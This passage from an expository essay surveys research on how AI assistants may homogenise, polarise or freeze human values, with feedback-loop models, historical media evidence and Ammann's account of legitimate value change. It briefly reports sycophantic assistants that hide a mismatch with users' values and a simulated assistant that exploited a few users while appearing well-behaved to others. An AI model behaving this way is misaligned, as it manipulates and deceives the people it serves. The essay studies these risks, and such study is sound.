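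The similarity figure needs some caution because differences in text length misled another study that used a similar method. In August 2026 Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on two Reddit forums had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. By November, Liu had withdrawn the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). Like Corpus and colleagues, Liu had used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the lists. With the model Liu used, longer texts have more similar embeddings whatever they are about. The conservatives' comments shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so their writing seemed to grow more diverse until 2022 and then suddenly stop doing so. The effect disappeared when Liu compared only comments of similar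 length.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found the same false signal in 575,000 Stack Exchange answers. The size of the error depends on the embedding model, and one model they tested was barely affected. Since the petitions became much longer, part of the 23 percent could be the same error. The change in vocabulary is harder to dismiss. Before the tool arrived, the most common verbs in petition titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent, although a petition can make the same demand with either kind of verb.

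### From similar prose to similar opinions

An analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and others, cited in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), found that AI made writing style more uniform but left the core content the same. Content seems more at risk of converging when an assistant chooses the argument. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five AI models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without the neurotic pursuit of sterility, a position only two of the nine human writers took.

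The newspaper presumably invited its contributors partly because they disagreed, so ordinary people might repeat each other more often. The comparison also concerns what models write on their own, whereas Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested what happens when people write with a model's help. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to an assistant. Neutral essays were 68.9 percent more common among those who relied on it heavily than among those who had no access. The heavy users had chosen to rely on it, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. They also said their essays were less in their own voice, which suggests the assistant had changed their text more than it had changed them.

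*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, liberal and conservative commenters grew further apart in political slant, relative to a comparison group, and became less hostile. But its estimates imply that these commenters' slant hardly changed, and that the gap opened because the comparison group drifted towards the centre.

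When people let an assistant make judgements for them, those judgements can also change without any change in people's opinions. Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, where a detection tool classified 21 percent of reviews as AI-generated. Compared with human reviews of the same papers, the AI reviews focused less on whether a paper was clear and important and more on whether its results were reproducible and its methods would scale. Their scores were also a full point higher on average. The standards for publishing research could therefore shift even if reviewers' own values stayed the same.

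## Models of value change across a whole population

Most of the effects found so far are small. Whether they matter to a civilisation depends on what happens when hundreds of millions of people experience them repeatedly for years. No trial can run at that scale, so researchers write down rules for how people and AI systems affect each other and work out the consequences. These models can show which quantities determine whether a small influence stays small, but not how strong the influence is.

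### Why small effects may cancel, fade or accumulate

Götz and others claimed in 2022 that small psychological effects become meaningful at scale and over time. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* disputes their argument, and *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) illustrates statistically how effects can grow or shrink over time.

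How far repeated conversations move someone's views depends on how the effect of each one fades. Suppose that someone has a political conversation with an assistant every month, that each moves her views 10 points, and that 4 of those points remain a month later, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o. If every effect keeps shrinking to 40 percent of its size each month, she will never start a conversation more than 6.7 points from her original position (4 + 1.6 + 0.64 and so on). But if the 4 points that survive the first month are permanent, she will have moved 48 points after a year. A single follow-up after one month can't distinguish these cases.

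*Not all effects are indispensable* points out that people sometimes resist attempts to change their views, so an effect that is large in a study can be unimportant elsewhere. Weeks of covert persuasion about a basic income had a weak effect, which is another reason not to estimate the total effect by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

Assistants' influences can also cancel out between people, if one popular assistant nudges its users to the left and another to the right. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that assistants may be too alike for this to happen. They asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models tended to shift the posts in similar directions. When improving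 posts, for example, Gemma 3 made them more favourable towards every topic except atheism.

They then modelled a network in which people read each other's edited posts. Each person's opinion is a mixture of her original opinion, with weight s, and the opinions she reads. Each edit moves an opinion a fraction k of the way towards the AI's own position. If everyone is equally stubborn, influence is evenly balanced and the AI edits every post, then

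long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)k)

The one-off shift is how much the average opinion would change if the AI edited everyone's original opinion once. With s = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so edits that first move the average by 2 points eventually move it by almost 4. With s = 0.6 and the same k, the multiplier is 0.6, so the network weakens the effect. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60 percent of them using the AI, the shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

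Even then, the shift is limited because people in this model never fully abandon their original opinions. They also take every edited post at face value, whereas real readers may discount prose that sounds AI-written.

### A loop that counts the same evidence twice

In that network, the AI's position stays fixed, but in the mathematical model that Qiu and colleagues built alongside their WildChat study, the AI learns from the people it influences. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number, and at each step everyone gets a new measurement with some random error. Each person has a private estimate, the average of her own measurements, and a combined estimate, which also includes what the AI tells her. The AI forms its combined estimate from everyone else's.

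Combining estimates sensibly means giving more weight to the more certain source. To account for trust, the AI in the model multiplies each person's stated certainty by a fraction λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by a fraction λ₂.

Nobody keeps track of where the evidence came from, so people can count the same evidence more than once. A woman who has made ten measurements reports her estimate to the AI, which works it into its answer. She takes the answer as independent support and becomes more certain, although it is partly based on her own measurements. She then reports her greater certainty to the AI, which passes it on to everyone, including her.

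Whether these echoes die out depends on how much certainty survives a round trip. For each unit of certainty the AI holds, every person takes on λ₂ units, and the AI takes back λ₁ of that from each of the N − 1 people. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

For 101 agents, meaning one AI and 100 people, a small difference in trust puts the group on one side or the other.

| Trust in each direction | Certainty returned by one round trip | After 10 round trips | After 20 round trips |
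|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.11 | 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 | 6.7 | 45 |

Below the threshold, the echoes fade and new measurements bring the group to the truth. Above it, echoes of the earliest measurements grow faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes more and more certain of an answer that contains the errors in those measurements. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a round trip returning 1.1, and every run settled on a wrong value.

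The theorem as printed contains a slip. According to the theorem, private estimates have no chance of reaching the truth above the threshold. But a private estimate is an average of someone's own measurements, which the AI can't affect, so it always approaches the truth as measurements accumulate. The proof in the appendix is about the combined estimate, and the theorem makes sense if "private" is changed to "combined".

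Even the corrected theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a wrong answer may be only slightly wrong. With 101 agents and trust of 0.11, the model's equations imply a typical final error 2 or 3 percent as large as the error in a single measurement. The locked-in evidence comes from 100 people over roughly the first twenty steps, so most of their errors average out. Stronger trust locks the answer in sooner and makes the error larger.

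The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and an AI might do the same. If it split a total trust of 1 equally among its users, the group would cross the threshold only if they trusted the AI's estimate more than their own, however many users there were.

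Double counting may be avoidable as well. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested language models trained to discount reports that repeat earlier ones. In a three-round simulation with artificial people, this training reduced drift and two related errors by 65 to 91 percent on average. The training corrects only the AI's double counting. To avoid the same mistake, real users would still need to know how much of an answer came from people like themselves.

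Above all, the model is about beliefs about questions that have a true answer. It could apply to whether a vaccine is safe, but there may be no measurement that shows how much liberty is worth relative to equality. A similar loop might make people overconfident in their values, but the theorem doesn't prove this, and it can't be used to define a mistaken value.

### One hundred simulated agents

To get closer to moral and political opinion, Qiu and colleagues replaced the equations with language models. They used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people with different opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an "authority". In each round, the authority consulted the group's opinions and gave its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs. They treated the authority as an expert, but its only information about the topic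 was what the model already contained and what the group told it.

Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On each of the four topics, opinions converged at either about 0.1 or about 0.9. On whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring, the agents began in two opposing camps, with an average near 0.5, and finished close together at around 0.9. Eight runs with various topics and starting opinions gave similar results.

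The convergence is easy to understand, since all the agents were listening to the same adviser. The extremity is harder to interpret, because the agents had to state their opinion in fewer than ten words and were instructed not to call the issue complex and to take an "unambiguous stance". These rules would have made it hard to say that Ginsburg had made an understandable mistake. A rerun without the demand for an unambiguous stance would show whether the loop or the prompt pushes opinions to extremes. A second rerun, with an authority that never learned from the group, would show how much the loop adds to ordinary deference.

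### When several assistants compete

Real people can choose between assistants, which could make a population divide instead of converge. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each company trains on feedback from its own users, the assistants may move apart, attract more one-sided audiences and then move further apart.

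The researchers tested the middle step by training two copies of the same model on artificial feedback. For one copy, 90 percent of the feedback reflected Democrats' survey answers, and for the other, 90 percent reflected Republicans'. On political questions that were not in the training, the two copies gave different answers 12 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the model. With gentler training, which the researchers tried on two models, the answers differed only 3 or 4 percent of the time. Mixing the two audiences' feedback also reduced the differences, from 32 to 4 percent in a smaller model when the feedback was fully mixed.

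Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four assistants. Small initial differences between the assistants grew if users cared enough about whether an assistant's politics matched their own and the assistants responded strongly enough to feedback. The experimental data don't settle whether such differences would grow, because that depends on how clearly people notice political differences between assistants. Nobody has yet tested whether users would choose between the two trained copies based on their politics.

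An AI system that learns from its users could make a population more uniform or more divided, depending partly on whose feedback the company uses. A measure of overall diversity could miss the danger of division, because two camps that differ sharply from each other can score as very diverse even when the people within each camp agree.

### An assistant that pulls people towards their past

All these models concern assistants that spread opinions from one person to another. An assistant with a long memory could do something different and hold each person to opinions she already had. Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that keeps a record of its user's values. In its simplest form, for one person, the model is

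rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

- V is the person's current values, represented as a position in a space of possible values.
- M is the assistant's record of her values.
- E is the set of values that would serve her best in her present environment.
- α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record.
- w is how quickly she learns from experience which values suit her environment.
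- λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. It has nothing to do with the trust levels in Qiu and colleagues' model.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", and admit in a footnote that this usage may not be standard. α stands for how closely the assistant's conversation follows its record of the user, and how much that influences her. "Influence" would be a clearer name, because "alignment strength" is easily misread as a measure of how well the assistant serves its user or whether its goals are safe.

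Tomašev and colleagues also call E "optimal", but only in the sense that people who hold those values get on best in current conditions. In a society that rewards informers, the optimal values would include a willingness to inform on one's neighbours. They do not claim that E is morally right, and they say that a strong pull towards older values might protect people if society were abandoning human rights.

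Suppose the environment changes at a steady speed v. Eventually the person and the assistant's record both change at that speed too, but each runs behind. For the record to keep moving at v, it has to be v/λ behind the person. The assistant therefore pulls her back with a force of αv/λ, and she must be far enough behind the environment for learning to overcome that pull and still move her at v. Her steady lag is

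lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

With the paper's default values (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the factor is 0.2/0.005 = 40, compared with 1/w = 20 without the assistant's influence. The person's values would therefore suit the environment of 40 steps ago rather than 20 steps ago. A step has no fixed length, so 40 steps could mean 40 days or 40 years.

Comparing the two is more useful, because the result doesn't depend on the length of a step. The assistant multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ. An assistant that pulls as fast as it learns doubles the lag, while one that learns ten times as fast as it pulls adds only 10 percent. In both cases, the person's values lag further behind the environment but still change as fast as it does, so they aren't locked in.

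The environment may also depend on people's values, since laws and institutions respond to them. Tomašev and colleagues add a term for this and find that institutions change more slowly when people do. If institutions follow people at a rate of 0.05 (an invented figure) and the model's other parameters stay the same, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The assistants' influence lowers that fraction to a third.

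### Sudden shocks, faster updates and flattery

Tomašev and colleagues also changed the environment abruptly, as a war or a new technology might. People took longer to recover when α was higher, because the assistant's record still described them as they were before the shock. In one run, a group with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while a group with α = 0.5 seemed stuck with its old values for the rest of the simulation.

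That run covered only 120 steps after the shock, too few to show a trap. With the other values at their defaults, the equations imply that the remaining gap eventually halves every 14 steps without an assistant's influence, every 32 steps when α = 0.1, and every 89 steps when α = 0.5. The paper itself proves that the effect of a shock always dies away. The model therefore predicts a delay rather than permanent lock-in, though the delay could still be disastrous if the population needs to adapt quickly.

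Faster updating shortens the delay, because an assistant that drops its user's old preferences can't hold her to them. Raising the update rate λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the steady lag factor from 40 to 24. Recovery from shocks was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updating could make the assistant's behaviour swing back and forth.

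A shared AI may need to update slowly instead. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models two groups who talk mostly among themselves and learn from one AI trained on the beliefs of both. When the AI updates fast, it absorbs the majority's overrepresented beliefs and feeds them back to everyone. Above a certain speed, practically no way of weighting the groups improves learning across a broad range of conditions. Learning does improve with a separate AI for each topic, trained on the beliefs of the group that knows that topic best. This is compatible with the DeepMind result because a personal assistant in that model learns only from its own user. Its record can be out of date but can't overrepresent a majority. A commercial assistant that remembers its user and also trains on everyone's conversations could have both problems.

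Tomašev and colleagues also suggest weakening α whenever a person's values fit her environment badly. The assistant would need some indirect signal of which values fit, as they acknowledge. A developer who chose that signal would be deciding when users ought to change their minds.

Sycophancy enters the model in a limited way. People use an assistant less as they notice that its record no longer matches their values:

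probability of use = e^(−γ(1 − s)d²)

Here d is the distance between the person's values and the record, γ is how sensitive she is to a mismatch, and s, for sycophancy, is how well flattery hides it. With the default γ of 5 and d = 0.5, she would use an honest assistant (s = 0) 29 percent of the time. If the assistant were sycophantic, with s = 0.8, she would use it 78 percent of the time.

This harms her because the assistant acts on her behalf using an outdated record. But in these equations, using the assistant more doesn't increase α, so flattery doesn't change her values. This is odd, since someone who talks to an assistant twice as often presumably gives it more chances to influence her. The model therefore probably understates any effect of sycophancy on values.

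### Moving values and holding them still

An assistant can thus do harm by pushing people's values in a new direction, as a slanted chatbot might, or by preventing those values from changing for the better.

An extension of the DeepMind model lets us compare the two. The developer gives every assistant a fixed set of values, C, in addition to its user's record, and the record moves towards C at some rate. If that rate is 0.1, the other parameters are at their defaults and the environment doesn't change, each person ends up exactly halfway between C and the values that suit her environment. Unlike the lag, this displacement is permanent, and it pulls everyone towards C even if they never talk to each other. The developer need not intend it. A shared slant of the kind that Tsirtsis and colleagues found could have the same effect.

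The two dangers would also look different in a trial, because people change more than a comparison group when an assistant pushes them towards new values, and less when it keeps their values fixed. A researcher who looked only for extra change would conclude that the second kind of assistant was harmless. Trials lasting a few weeks can hardly detect that an assistant is keeping values fixed, because most people's values would barely change in that time anyway. Researchers would need to study people whose values are likely to be changing, such as students leaving home, new parents or recent migrants.

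### Untested assumptions

The most important number in each of these models is not based on observation. In the DeepMind simulations, the weight given to the assistant's influence, α, is 0.1 by default, twice the weight given to either other people's influence or learning from experience. That would make personal assistants an extraordinarily strong influence on values. If α were 0.01, the lag factor would be 22 instead of 40, barely worse than with no assistant.

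Persuasion trials can't provide a value for α, which measures how strongly an assistant pulls a person towards what they used to think. The trials measure how far an assistant moves opinions towards a position it argues for. Other assumptions also need data.

| Assumption | Why it matters | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants pull people towards their past values | Without this pull, assistants cause no lag | Repeated surveys of values among people randomly given an assistant with a long memory or none |
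| An assistant's record updates slowly | The extra lag depends on α/λ | Companies' logs of how soon an assistant responds to a change its user reports |
| People take an AI's answers as independent evidence | Without double counting, the loop does not create false certainty | Experiments that tell some people their own earlier answers shaped the AI's reply |
| The AI learns from people it has already influenced | This closes the loop | Companies' records of which conversations they use in training |
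| Small effects persist when people meet them repeatedly | They otherwise level off | Several follow-ups after months of repeated use |
| People choose assistants for their political slant | This drives competing assistants apart | Blind choices between assistants trained on different audiences |

The DeepMind model also keeps the same people throughout, and Tomašev and colleagues say it applies only within a generation. Over a century, much of the change in a society's values may come from the young replacing the old. A child who grows up with an assistant has no adult values for it to preserve, so the pull towards past values may matter less for her than the values the developer built in.

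A trial could begin to measure α by recruiting people who have used the same assistant for several years and are about to go through a major change, such as starting university. The researchers would clear the assistant's memory for a random half of them and survey everyone's values for the next two years. If the people whose assistants kept the old memory changed more slowly, the difference would give a first estimate of α.

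## How television, schooling and political systems have changed values

AI assistants are too new for anyone to have followed their users for a generation. Television, schools and political systems have existed for much longer, and economists have estimated how much some of them changed what people want. To judge whether AI's effects are just ordinary cultural change, we need to know how large, fast and lasting such change has been.

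Values and institutions tend to change together, which makes causes hard to identify. A village that gets cable television may already be growing richer, and its attitudes might have changed anyway. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an accident of history or administration exposed some people to an institution but not others.

### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) studied what happened when cable television reached rural India. *All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018), which reran the analysis, describes the data as three yearly surveys of 2,700 households in 180 villages, 21 of which got cable between the first survey and the last.

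Jensen and Oster compared changes in attitudes, rather than their levels, between villages that got cable television and villages that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of women who accept wife-beating falls from 60 to 50 percent in the villages that get cable and from 55 to 52 percent in the others. The estimated effect of cable is the extra fall of 7 percentage points. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effect of fixed differences between villages and of any trend they share, but it gives a misleading estimate if the cable villages were already changing faster.

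In the year cable television arrived, women became less tolerant of wife-beating, less likely to prefer a son and less likely to be pregnant, and they gained more say in household decisions. Jensen and Oster estimate that some of these effects were about as large as the effect of five years of education.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones reproduced most of these results but found them narrower than they had seemed. Cable had no effect on women with no education, who made up 54 percent of the sample. Attitudes changed on only three of the six questions about beatings. Jensen and Oster had also wrongly described the question with the strongest response as being about a wife whose family failed to provide expected jewellery or money. Interviewers had actually asked about a wife who took household money for herself. Without that question, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant.

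In *How scientific are scientific replications?* (Development Impact), the economist Berk Özler criticised an earlier version of the replication. He considered it arbitrary to drop the question with the strongest effect, and counted 54 subgroup tests in one table, enough for some to look significant by chance. Jensen and Oster replied that their result on beatings remained significant in 17 of 18 ways of constructing the measure. The average effect is probably real, but 21 villages and three surveys provide little evidence of how large it is or how long it lasts. The study also recorded only whether a village had cable, so it can't show which programmes mattered.

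### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

The Brazilian evidence covers a longer period and includes more detail about the programmes. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied Rede Globo, a network with a near-monopoly on producing Brazil's soap operas, or novelas. Most Brazilians watched the eight o'clock novela. According to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), 72 percent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21 percent had one. Brazilian women in 1970 were having nearly six children on average.

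Globo's television signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years. Where it was available, a woman was 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a reduction of about 5 percent. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women was associated with a similar reduction. The signal could account for about 7 percent of the country's overall decline in fertility.

In a 2008 version of the paper, La Ferrara and colleagues describe several checks. Governments had given broadcasting licences to political allies, which makes it less likely that Globo went where birth rates were already falling. Fertility began to fall only after the signal arrived, and a signal in neighbouring areas made no difference. A rival network that relied on imported Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect, so television in general doesn't seem to explain the decline.

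Parents also named their babies after the characters. In areas with the signal, there was a 33 percent chance that the twenty most popular names included one from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 percent elsewhere.

The military government that had promoted Globo was more interested in populating remote areas than in family planning. Some of the writers wanted to spread new ideas about women's independence, but Globo was a business that needed viewers. So commercial media can change family life without a government asking for it.

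Birth data are more reliable evidence than survey answers, but they don't show why women wanted fewer children. Fertility fell more after novelas about people rising in society. Viewers may have come to value independence more, or they may have kept their values and concluded that having fewer children helps a family rise.

### Fox News and American voters

Political news raises a further problem, because conservatives choose to watch conservative channels. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used variation in channel numbers, which had little to do with politics. People watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65, and local cable companies had often assigned positions in the order that channels joined.

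A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) led people to watch Fox News for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among those who watched more for this reason, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.3 points. Fox's position didn't predict how an area had voted before the channel existed, or how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox. It should have predicted satellite viewing if cable companies had given Fox better positions in places that liked it. Extra viewing of the more liberal MSNBC had no clear effect.

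Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers choose channels close to their own views, and those views move towards what they watch. In this model, removing Fox from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew as Fox's audience grew and its slant increased. The later figures depend much more on the model's assumptions than the 0.3-point estimate does.

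The estimate for 2000 roughly confirms earlier work by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, who compared places with and without Fox. Nearly 40 percent of the places they counted as lacking the channel had it, but correcting this error still left an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

In the model, cable news also increased polarisation by about as much as surveys recorded over a decade. Ali Yurukoglu called that increase "fairly modest" in an interview with the American Economic Association. Pursuing viewers can't fully explain Fox's slant, because the channel would have attracted a larger audience if it had been much more centrist.

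### Chinese textbooks

Governments often use schools, unlike commercial television, to change values on purpose. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high school politics course, one group of provinces at a time. One of the textbook's writers predicted that "it will influence an entire generation of young people". Within a province, the last students to enter high school before the change studied entirely different material from those who entered a year later.

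Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared neighbouring year groups who had and had not taken the new course. The course moved views of government, democracy and markets by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in the direction the government wanted. Students who took it trusted officials more, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. The effect also appeared among older students, so it lasted at least into university.

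Other parts of the programme failed. The course had no significant effect on national or ethnic identity, and support for protecting the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one intended. Students invested less in stocks and bonds, but their political activity did not change significantly.

The students' answers ranged widely, and many rated the authorities poorly, which suggests they had not simply learned which answers were acceptable. Trust in banks, strangers and other non-governmental groups did not rise either, although it might have if the course had made people more agreeable in general. A larger concern is that only 18.6 percent of the invited students replied. Cantoni and colleagues later surveyed 347 of the students who had not replied, and the effects were in the same direction as in the original survey on 8 of 12 measures.

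Some of these changes are in beliefs, such as how common students think bribery is, but scepticism about majority rule is closer to a value. The course influenced students even though they knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught, and many could find other views online.

### East Germans after reunification

East and West Germans lived under different political systems for four decades. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln, 2005) found that after reunification East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention than West Germans, even after allowing for their economic interests. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

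Becker and others argued in 2020 that the division of Germany was not a clean experiment, because East and West already differed before it and many people left the East before 1961. The pattern by age somewhat weakens this objection, since a fixed regional difference wouldn't grow with years spent under communism.

Even if communism caused the difference, it may not have done so through indoctrination. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* explains that people may also have become used to a large state. A political system can therefore change values by getting people used to a way of life, as well as by teaching them.

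Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln expected the views of East and West Germans to converge completely in one to two generations. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to hold the state responsible for the financial security of groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. These gaps shrank by 4 to 7 points by 2002, but then narrowed much more slowly. The gap for the sick shrank by only 1.5 points between 2002 and 2017, to 9.8 points. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close, though the gap for the unemployed was on course to close by 2025.

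The views of individual East and West Germans had mostly stopped converging by 2002, and the gap narrowed after that mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Part of communism's effect faded within a generation, but families passed some of it on. Germans born in the 1990s to eastern parents still favoured state support more than those with western parents, wherever they lived. West Germans had also moved towards the eastern view, so the shrinking gap doesn't mean that East Germans had returned to the views they would have held without communism.

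### Why these effects can't be ranked

The three-year Chinese course moved opinions by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and switching to X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved them by 0.12. These effects aren't directly comparable, because the X researchers asked about current events as soon as the experiment ended, while the Chinese students answered broader questions up to several years after leaving school.

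The size of a shift in standard deviations also depends on who is in the sample. A one-point shift is half a standard deviation in a group whose answers have a standard deviation of 2, but a quarter in a more varied group with a standard deviation of 4. Students at one elite university may be unusually alike, so a shift among them could look larger by this measure than the same shift in a more varied group.

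The Brazilian and American estimates aren't comparable. The fall of 0.5 points in births is an average over all women in areas with the signal, including those who never watched, while the 0.3 points for Fox applies only to people who watched more because of its position in the channel lineup. Still, the studies show that an institution can shift attitudes within a year, and that some shifts outlast the institution by decades.

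### Which features of AI are new

Several features of AI might make this history a poor guide. A feature is new in kind if no earlier institution had it at any scale, and new in degree if earlier institutions had less of it.

Priests, tutors and salesmen have always adapted their words to the listener, but AI systems can do this for far more people at once. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, such tailoring added little to persuasion. The privacy of conversations with AI may matter more. The whole country could watch a novela and object to it, but when the assistant in Williams and colleagues' simulation singled out a few exploitable users, the other users saw only good behaviour.

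Automatic optimisation is partly new, because a trained system can find a strategy that nobody chose. The polarising recommender did this in simulation, though no study has shown it happening to real users. Television executives also respond to audiences, but when MSNBC moved left from about 2006 as a business strategy, people had chosen that strategy and could be asked to defend it.

Teaching has always involved conversation, and China's politics course presumably included plenty of it. AI differs in kind because it lets one speaker hold separate conversations with millions of people at once. A government that wanted to persuade a population in person used to need thousands of teachers, who could soften the message or refuse to deliver it.

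Societies depended on a few suppliers before AI. One network made nearly all of Brazil's novelas, and a typical novela drew 60 to 80 million viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu calculate that cable news could influence elections much more if fewer companies owned it. The same concern applies to AI, especially if competing assistants lean the same way, but today's users have more choice than Brazilian viewers or Chinese pupils had.

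AI assistants have spread much faster than television did, though this is a difference of degree. Televisions took two decades to spread from 8 to 81 percent of Brazilian households, while ChatGPT reached about 500 million weekly users in less than two and a half years. A company can also change an assistant for all its users in a day, so it can spread or correct a mistake faster than a ministry can replace textbooks. But rapid adoption need not change values quickly, as the slow convergence in Germany after 2002 suggests.

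Cable channels already adapt to the audiences they influence, so AI systems that learn from the people they influence are also new mainly in degree. But a channel can learn little from audience figures about what each viewer thinks, while an AI assistant can learn from users' own words and repeat their ideas to others without saying where they came from.

An assistant with a long memory could also keep reminding a person of her past values, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues. No broadcaster could do that, but families do something similar when parents pass on the values of a state that no longer exists.

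## Tests for whether a person's value change is legitimate

Television, schools and political systems have all changed people's values, and few people would object to every one of those changes. A Brazilian woman who came to want a smaller family may be glad that she did. To say that an AI system has corrupted someone's values, we need a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and we can't tell them apart by their size.

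### Ammann's value change problem

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* (2023), AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. AI can therefore do harm by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones.

Her main examples are Daniel and Elsa, who both come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that his friend hears something valuable in the music. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually grows to love it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to Daniel. Since both end up with the same value, the difference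 must lie in how they acquired it.

Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution works or a decision comes about. An election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. She doubts that we can judge a change in values by its result, because the change also alters the standard the person would use to judge it. Daniel now thinks his weeks of jazz were well spent, but he would have called them a waste of time before his values changed.

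A third listener, Finley, has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley a steady stream of videos about its joys. Within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and the platform picked the videos largely for commercial reasons. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The effects found in experiments with real feeds look more like Finley's case than Elsa's.

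Some people reject Ammann's first premise and hold that a person's fundamental values never change, only her views about how to serve them. Perhaps Daniel always valued beautiful music and merely discovered that jazz was beautiful. But Elsa's cult also changed something about what she wants, and we would still need to explain why that was wrong.

### When AI prevents a legitimate change

Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. The assistant optimises for the values he already has, so he never encounters anything he would have had to learn to love. George likes the suggestions, so he has no complaint. Ammann argues that he is still worse off if this happens throughout his life, because he has lost some of his freedom to decide what kind of person to become. She draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is good, and so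 should protect their ability to change their minds.

One way to lose that ability is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple, usually numerical measure replaces a person's richer values. A student arrives at university curious about history and leaves caring about her grade average. She pays attention to what is graded, so she becomes less likely to notice anything else, including things she might have come to care about.

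Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect. A recruiter who reads applications by hand may come across an odd one and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI system that screens applications by the firm's existing criteria will ignore whatever those criteria omit, and will do so more consistently than any human. Measures are useful, since without grades it would be hard to compare a pupil's work in mathematics with her work in history, but they become dangerous when nobody can notice what they miss.

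A test applied only to changes that occur will miss George's case, because he didn't change. To cover it, the test must also apply to the changes he would have gone through without the assistant.

### Process tests

Under a process test, a change's legitimacy depends on whether the person directed it, whether anyone deceived her, and whether she could have resisted. Ammann looks at how far the person determined the process herself and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult's methods then weakened her ability to leave.

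*Constructive Alignment* turns part of the requirement about deception into a formula, which it calls epistemic integrity:

E[error(b at step t + 1)] ≤ error(b at step t)

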